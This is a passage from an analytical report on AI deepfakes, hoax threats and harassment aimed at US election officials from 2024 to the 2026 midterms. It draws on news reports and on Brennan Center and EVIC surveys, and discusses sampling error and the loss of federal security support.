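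Officials answered all three videos quickly, but they did not measure how many viewers believed the videos or saw the corrections. In Bucks County, local Republicans worried that the video would discourage people from voting by mail, and the speed of the county's reply does not show whether the video had that effect.

### The bomb threats on Election Day

NPR (2024) reported that polling places in Georgia, Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Arizona received hoax bomb threats on November 5. The FBI (2024) said that many appeared to come from Russian email domains and that none so far was credible. Fontes and Raffensperger both blamed Russia. The FBI's more careful wording was justified because an email address does not prove who wrote the message.

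The threats led at least two polling places in Fulton County, Georgia, to close temporarily, CyberScoop reported. Both reopened after about 30 minutes, and the county asked a court for permission to keep them open later, according to The Jerusalem Post. Fontes said Arizona had not closed any polling places because of the threats or turned any voters away, the Arizona Mirror (2024) reported that day. He called the threats a "probing attack".

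It is unknown whether AI played any part in the threats. A senior FBI official told NBC Chicago that the messages were similar in language and structure. The threats to Maricopa and Pima counties in Arizona were identical, according to local reporting listed in the Brennan Center (2025) log of the incidents. Benson had feared that people would use AI to produce threats in bulk, but sending the same email many times doesn't require AI. The senders could have used AI to write the original, but they don't seem to have used it to vary the messages.

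### What may have gone unrecorded

None of these incidents involved an AI clone of an election official, and nobody established that AI had written threats against officials in any of them. Someone may still have tried either one. A covert fake that fails may leave no trace, because the election worker hangs up and calls the real office. If it succeeds, the result may look like an ordinary mistake, such as a polling place closing at the wrong time. Threatening letters and emails usually contain no sign of whether AI was used to write them.

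Arizona's bomb threats show how incomplete first reports can be. On Election Day afternoon, Fontes said the threats concerned four locations, all in Navajo County. Attorney General Kris Mayes later revealed that 10 of the state's 15 counties had received them, twice as many as the public had known, according to the Arizona Mirror's *Ten Arizona counties were targeted by Russian hoax bomb threats* (2024). If officials took that long to count bomb threats, they could easily miss a strange phone call to a clerk.

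Under-reporting is less of a problem for fakes aimed at the public. A fake video of a secretary of state has to reach a large audience to do much harm, and by then journalists or the secretary's own staff will probably have seen it. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against a widely seen fake video than against a fake call to a small office.

### Why AI had so little visible effect

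A week after the vote, NPR reported no indication so far that foreign influence efforts had swayed the results. This early judgment covered all foreign efforts, whether or not they used AI. Fontes made his remarks about the video and the bomb threats in the days around the election, when he was trying to reassure voters, so they are not a considered judgment of his earlier warnings.

Some people credited preparation. AP's *A staged video claimed to show someone destroying ballots* attributed Bucks County's quick response to four years of drills, public outreach and closer work with the police, and reported that the same work had helped in New Hampshire. Jennifer Schorn, the Bucks County district attorney, said of the response, "I felt like it worked the way it was supposed to." But she also said it was fast because people spoke up. Residents and a local police chief had alerted her office,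 and the election board knew what its own envelopes looked like. Good relations with the public and the police probably helped, as Arizona's planning guide had predicted, but neither response depended on training about AI. Preparation is also a better explanation for why an attack failed than for why so few people seem to have tried one. The charges against Kramer may have deterred other American consultants, but probably not a Russian network.

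Another possibility is that officials overestimated the threat. Reuters reported before the vote that fake videos of Kamala Harris had attracted little interest, and the three voters who sued Kramer had recognized his fake without help. But people who sue over a fake are more likely than most to have spotted it, and when the former party chair returned one of the calls she had missed, the woman who answered said she had heard from President Biden. Kramer's clone was cheap and took little more than an hour to make. The technology was good enough for such an attack by January 2024, so if officials did overestimate the threat, they probably overestimated how many people would want to use it against them.

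The known incidents are best explained by older methods being good enough. Whoever made the Bucks County video needed only an actor and printed envelopes, and emailed bomb threats were enough to close polling places. Scanlan's remark about a live impersonator suggests that an older method would have worked for the New Hampshire call too, although using AI meant Kramer didn't have to find an impersonator. This explanation is compatible with officials having overestimated the threat, because people have less reason to use AI when a cheaper or more familiar method works. But it is less reassuring about later elections. Lyu's comment about hand movements described the models available in October 2024, and a network that hired actors then might stop once AI could do the job as well.

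Researchers would need a record of attempted attacks as well as successful ones to tell these explanations apart. If preparation stopped attacks, offices would have logs of fake calls and emails that staff caught by checking with a colleague, and trained offices would have caught more of them than untrained ones. If the threat was smaller than officials thought, even offices that kept careful logs would have recorded few attempts. Unannounced test calls could show whether training helps, without waiting for a real attack.

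Testing whether older methods were enough would require evidence about the attackers' choices, such as whether they considered AI and what it would have cost them. Investigators have such evidence for Kramer because they obtained his emails and interviewed him. For the Russian videos, the public has only the videos themselves and the agencies' statements about who made them.

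## What local officials told surveys, and how they approached the 2026 midterms

Unlike the 2024 news reports, surveys can pick up abuse that officials kept to themselves. In the Brennan Center's surveys, roughly a third of local election officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse, and by 2026 most were worried about AI. But the published results don't show whether any of the abuse involved AI.

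### The Brennan Center's figures

The figures below come from the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024), which also gives the 2023 result, and from its successors, *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025) and *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of survey | – | Feb 23 to Mar 28 | Apr 15 to May 17 | Jan 27 to Feb 26 |
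| Replies used in results | 852 | 735 | 858 | 834 |
| Officials invited | – | 11,678 | 8,491 | 8,760 |
| Experienced threats, harassment or abuse | 30% | 36% | 38% | 32% |
| Use AI at work | – | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Want official guidance on using AI | – | 31% | 40% | 46% |

The 2024 survey asked officials whether anyone had ever harassed or abused them because of their job, and whether anyone had ever threatened them. Thirty-four percent reported harassment or abuse, and 14 percent reported a threat. Pop-up messages defined harassment as persistent, unwanted behavior that causes distress or fear, such as stalking. Abuse included demeaning or offensive comments, and a threat was an explicit or implied statement of an intention to cause harm. The combined figure counts anyone who answered yes to either question, so it includes officials who were insulted as well as those who received death threats.

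The Brennan Center's *Poll of Election Officials Finds Concerns About Safety, Political Interference* originally gave the 2024 total as 38 percent. The Center later lowered it to 36 percent after finding an error in its weighting, which adjusts the replies to match the real mix of regions and office sizes. The same correction lowered the figure for AI use from 7 percent to 5.

### Which changes are real

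Each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points, which allows for chance in who was sampled. The margin for the difference between two surveys is larger, about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), because both results could be off. The fall from 38 percent in 2025 to 32 percent in 2026 is 6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The 2-point rise from 2024 to 2025 is too small to distinguish from chance. The 4-point difference between 2024 and 2026 is also just within the margin, so the surveys don't establish that officials were better off in 2026 than in 2024.

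The 6-point rise from 2023 to 2024 is large enough to be meaningful, but the survey method changed between the two years. Benenson Strategy Group, a polling firm, ran the 2023 survey, and the Center ran the 2024 survey itself. The Center also reweighted only the 2024 results.

The margin of error doesn't account for bias in who chose to reply. About one in ten of the officials invited replied in 2025 and 2026, and fewer did in 2024. Officials with experience of threats may have been more eager to answer a survey about safety, but they may also have been warier of a link in an unexpected email, especially after anti-phishing training. Weighting by region and office size doesn't correct for either effect.

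The word "ever" also makes the trend hard to interpret. An official who was threatened in 2020 and answered consistently would say yes in every later year. If the later surveys kept the 2024 wording, the share could fall only through a change in who was answering. Some of the fall to 32 percent may reflect newcomers replacing officials who had bad experiences and quit. In 2024, 33 percent knew an election official or worker who had left at least partly out of fear for their safety, up from 22 percent the year before.

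This wording would also hide much of the effect Jocelyn Benson feared, that AI would multiply the threats officials receive. An official who received one abusive email in 2021 and 500 in 2025 would count once in each year.

### What officials said about AI

Officials who used AI at work mostly used it to draft social media posts and make graphics. The share of officials who had heard from a company selling AI products rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 19 percent in 2026. The growing demand for guidance was about how offices should use AI themselves, so it doesn't measure how many officials feared deepfakes.

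The most direct evidence of fear comes from the 2026 survey, in which 63 percent of officials were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, and 74 percent had the same concern about false information online. The published results for 2024 and 2025 have no comparable figure for AI, so it is unclear whether the worry was growing. In 2025, 81 percent were concerned about false election information spreading on social media, but that question was not about the effect on their work, so the lower figure in 2026 is not evidence that officials had become less concerned.

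The 63 percent figure combines very different worries. It would include a clerk who fears a voice clone of the secretary of state, one who expects hundreds of AI-written records requests, and one who thinks chatbots will give voters the wrong poll closing time. The figure shows that concern about AI extended well beyond a few prominent secretaries of state, but not how many local officials shared their fear of impersonation. It is also compatible with Michael Adams's view that AI was far down the list.

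Most officials who said they had been threatened had received at least one threat in person. The share was 62 percent in 2024 and 65 percent in 2026, when the office was the most common place, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). Threatening someone in person doesn't require AI, although a false story made with AI could have provoked some of these threats. The 2024 survey let officials choose several answers, and 53 percent of those who said they had been threatened had received a threat by phone, 33 percent by email and 31 percent on social media. AI could have helped produce some of those threats. These percentages come from only 105 people, 45 percent of whom had not reported the threat to law enforcement.

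### What other surveys found

The best independent check on these figures is a survey by the Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC), a research group that worked with Portland State University. *Today's Election Administration Landscape* (Gronke, Manson and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a third of local election officials had experienced personal harassment and more than half had received personal insults. The survey ran from August to October 2024, and EVIC says that 659 of the 3,105 officials in the sample replied, or 21 percent. This was at least twice the Brennan Center's response rate, and EVIC also accepted replies on paper.

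The harassment figure is close to the Brennan Center's, which makes it less likely that the Center's low response rate badly distorted its result. The reports of insults are harder to reconcile with the Center's survey, because its definition of abuse would cover many of them, yet only 34 percent of its respondents reported harassment or abuse that year. Some officials may consider insults part of the job rather than abuse, even when the survey shows them a definition.

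National averages also don't show how much harassment varies with the size of the jurisdiction. In the largest jurisdictions, 7 in 10 officials told EVIC they had experienced harassment. Most election offices are small, so their answers dominate averages based on the number of officials, but a large share of voters live in the places where harassment is most common. Gronke and colleagues also found that 30 percent of officials had reduced their contact with the public in response to threats and harassment. Less contact makes it harder to follow the advice in Arizona's planning guide to build relationships with the community before anyone needs to correct a fake.

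EVIC's one survey can't confirm the 2024 to 2026 trend that the Brennan Center reported. EVIC now includes AI among the subjects it rotates through its questionnaires, but in June 2026 its *2025 LEO Survey* still listed the 2025 results as forthcoming.

Officials could be confident in their own ability to run an election and still worry that AI and false information would make voters doubt the results. The University of Michigan surveyed the state's township and city leaders in spring 2026, and 92 percent were very confident that their jurisdiction could administer an accurate election that November, up from 87 percent in 2020 (CLOSUP's *Michigan local governments highly confident in election integrity, wary of disinformation*).

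A few days before the midterms, Lia Merivaki, a political scientist at Washington State University, presented survey data on election officials' concerns about AI. Officials worried most about the accuracy of AI-generated election content and about AI content undermining public trust (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). At the same event, Kevin Greene of Princeton reported that when chatbots did answer practical questions about voting, they were right about 92 to 95 percent of the time, and less often in Spanish. A wrong answer about where to vote causes trouble for a clerk even if no one meant to deceive the voter.

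### The loss of federal help

While more offices were using AI, they were losing much of their outside help with security. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told House Democrats in April 2026 that CISA had carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024 (*Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*). From early 2025, the Trump administration cut much of this work and dismissed the specialists who ran it or put them on leave. It also stopped funding a national network that election offices and vendors used to warn each other about attacks, according to Norden.

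The network's loss matters especially for detecting covert impersonation. A clerk who gets one strange call from a supposed state official may dismiss it as a prank. If clerks in six counties report the same call to a shared network, its staff can recognize a campaign and warn everyone else. Without the network, failed attempts are also more likely to go unrecorded.

The administration also closed an FBI task force and an intelligence center that dealt with foreign influence. In 2024, federal agencies had attributed fake videos about election offices to Russia within a day or so. County officials can point out that an envelope in a video is the wrong color, but they can't find out which foreign network made the video.

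The Brennan Center has fought the administration's election policies in court, and Norden was speaking to the president's opponents, but local officials also described a loss of federal help. Carly Koppes, the Republican clerk of Weld County, Colorado, had said in 2024 that she would be easy to fake. In April 2026 she told PBS that federal help had fallen to "zero support" (Landers, Schmitz and Jackson, in *Election officials sound alarm over political interference in midterms*). In the Brennan Center's 2025 survey, 61 percent of local officials were concerned about the cuts to CISA.

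In June 2025, hackers broke into the website Adrian Fontes's office ran for political candidates and replaced their photographs with pictures of Iran's late Ayatollah Khomeini. Fontes worked with state officials on the breach and delayed telling CISA because his office had "lost confidence" that the agency would cooperate in good faith. This distrust would remain even if Congress restored the funding, and an office that doesn't trust CISA may not report a suspicious call to it.

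States and private groups replaced some of what was lost. Former CISA specialists helped start the Election Security Exchange, which publishes threat analysis and security advice. By April 2026, at least 13 states had bought memberships in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a cybersecurity network for governments that had also lost its federal funding. Georgia's emergency management agency scanned and assessed election offices' systems. The nonprofit CivAI published an AI primer for election staff, *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), with Arizona State University and the Elections Group, which had helped design Arizona's deepfake drill.

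In the 2026 survey, 75 percent of local officials said their state or local government had not provided additional resources to address the federal cuts. Norden said 6 percent thought the response had fully made up for the cuts. He also argued that states and private groups cannot replace federal intelligence about foreign threats.

### Worries before the midterms

Much of the public discussion among officials in 2026 was about the federal government. Scott McDonell, the clerk of Dane County, Wisconsin, wondered whether the FBI would turn up to seize ballots and equipment. Derek Bowens, who runs elections in Durham County, North Carolina, was concerned about federal agents at polling places, though his biggest worry was the consequences of misinformation. Matt Crane of the Colorado clerks' association said someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail into the room where Archuleta County counts its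 ballots. Koppes said people had threatened to tar and feather her and, after learning she was pregnant, had sent her messages calling her unborn child "the seed of the devil". None of the four mentioned AI in the PBS broadcast, but this is weak evidence of how much they worried about it, because the report was about political interference and used short clips.

Specialists outside election offices made the link to AI more often. In August, Norden said that misinformation was leading to threats of violence against officials and that AI was part of the problem because it supported false conspiracy theories (Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). His view is plausible, since he works closely with election officials, but his organization's surveys don't measure AI's role in the threats. The Fulcrum's *Election officials preparing for AI-driven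 cyberattacks* called for more reliable funding to defend against AI-assisted attacks, a danger Benson had listed in 2023. In October, DiMolfetta reported that cooperation between the federal government, states and industry was weakening just as AI made deception easier for foreign operatives (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

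In early October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes this case and the Brennan Center's tests of popular chatbots. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A clerk would therefore have had little reason to trust a chatbot's answer about whether a voicemail was real, and calling the supposed sender was still the better check.

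### The letters of October 2026

The most widespread known attack on election offices before the midterms came in October, when suspicious letters, many containing white powder, went to election offices in at least 32 states and to more than three dozen members of Congress from both parties. Authorities intercepted letters to offices in Ohio, Minnesota and Connecticut. Others reached offices in Arizona, Oklahoma and Delaware, where staff had to evacuate. Preliminary tests found nothing hazardous, according to *Mystery mailings put Congress and election offices on edge* (Walker, 2026). As of October 20, investigators had not established who sent the letters or whether they were all connected.

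Some letters named the Democratic Socialists of America as the sender and carried a New York return address that the group had not occupied since 2013. The group denied any involvement. If the denial is true, the sender impersonated a known organization using only an old address on an envelope. AI could have written the letters, but there is no public evidence that it did, and the powder caused the evacuations. As with the emailed bomb threats of 2024, a simple, familiar method was enough to disrupt election offices in many states at once.

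### The vote and its aftermath

Election Day, November 3, passed calmly. The federal intervention that many officials had prepared for did not happen, and no leading state or national Republican contested the outcome that night (Huseman, 2026, *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*). Officials did not know whether their preparations had deterred anyone. Decisive margins also left little room to challenge the results.

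The two officials best known for warning about AI both won their elections. Fontes beat the Republican Alex Kolodin to win a second term as Arizona's secretary of state, and will oversee the state's 2028 presidential election (Hupka, 2026, *Democrat elected to oversee 2028 election in Arizona*). Benson beat the Republican John James in the race for governor of Michigan (Associated Press, 2026, *Democrat Jocelyn Benson wins election for governor in Michigan*). She remains secretary of state until she takes office as governor in January, when someone else will take charge of the state's elections.

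In late November, as Arizona certified its results, Fontes said that the lack of huge protests showed the public had rejected election conspiracies (Beck (2026), in *Americans done with election conspiracy theories, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes says*). There are other possible explanations for the calm. People have less reason to protest when the result isn't close, and a quiet month after one election doesn't show that those who believed the earlier claims have changed their minds.

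No election official seems to have publicly reported an AI impersonation or an AI-written threat in the three weeks after the vote. That is too short a time to conclude that there were none. In 2024, for example, the magician who cloned Biden's voice did not come forward until a month after the calls. The Brennan Center's 2026 survey closed more than eight months before Election Day, so it doesn't cover this period.
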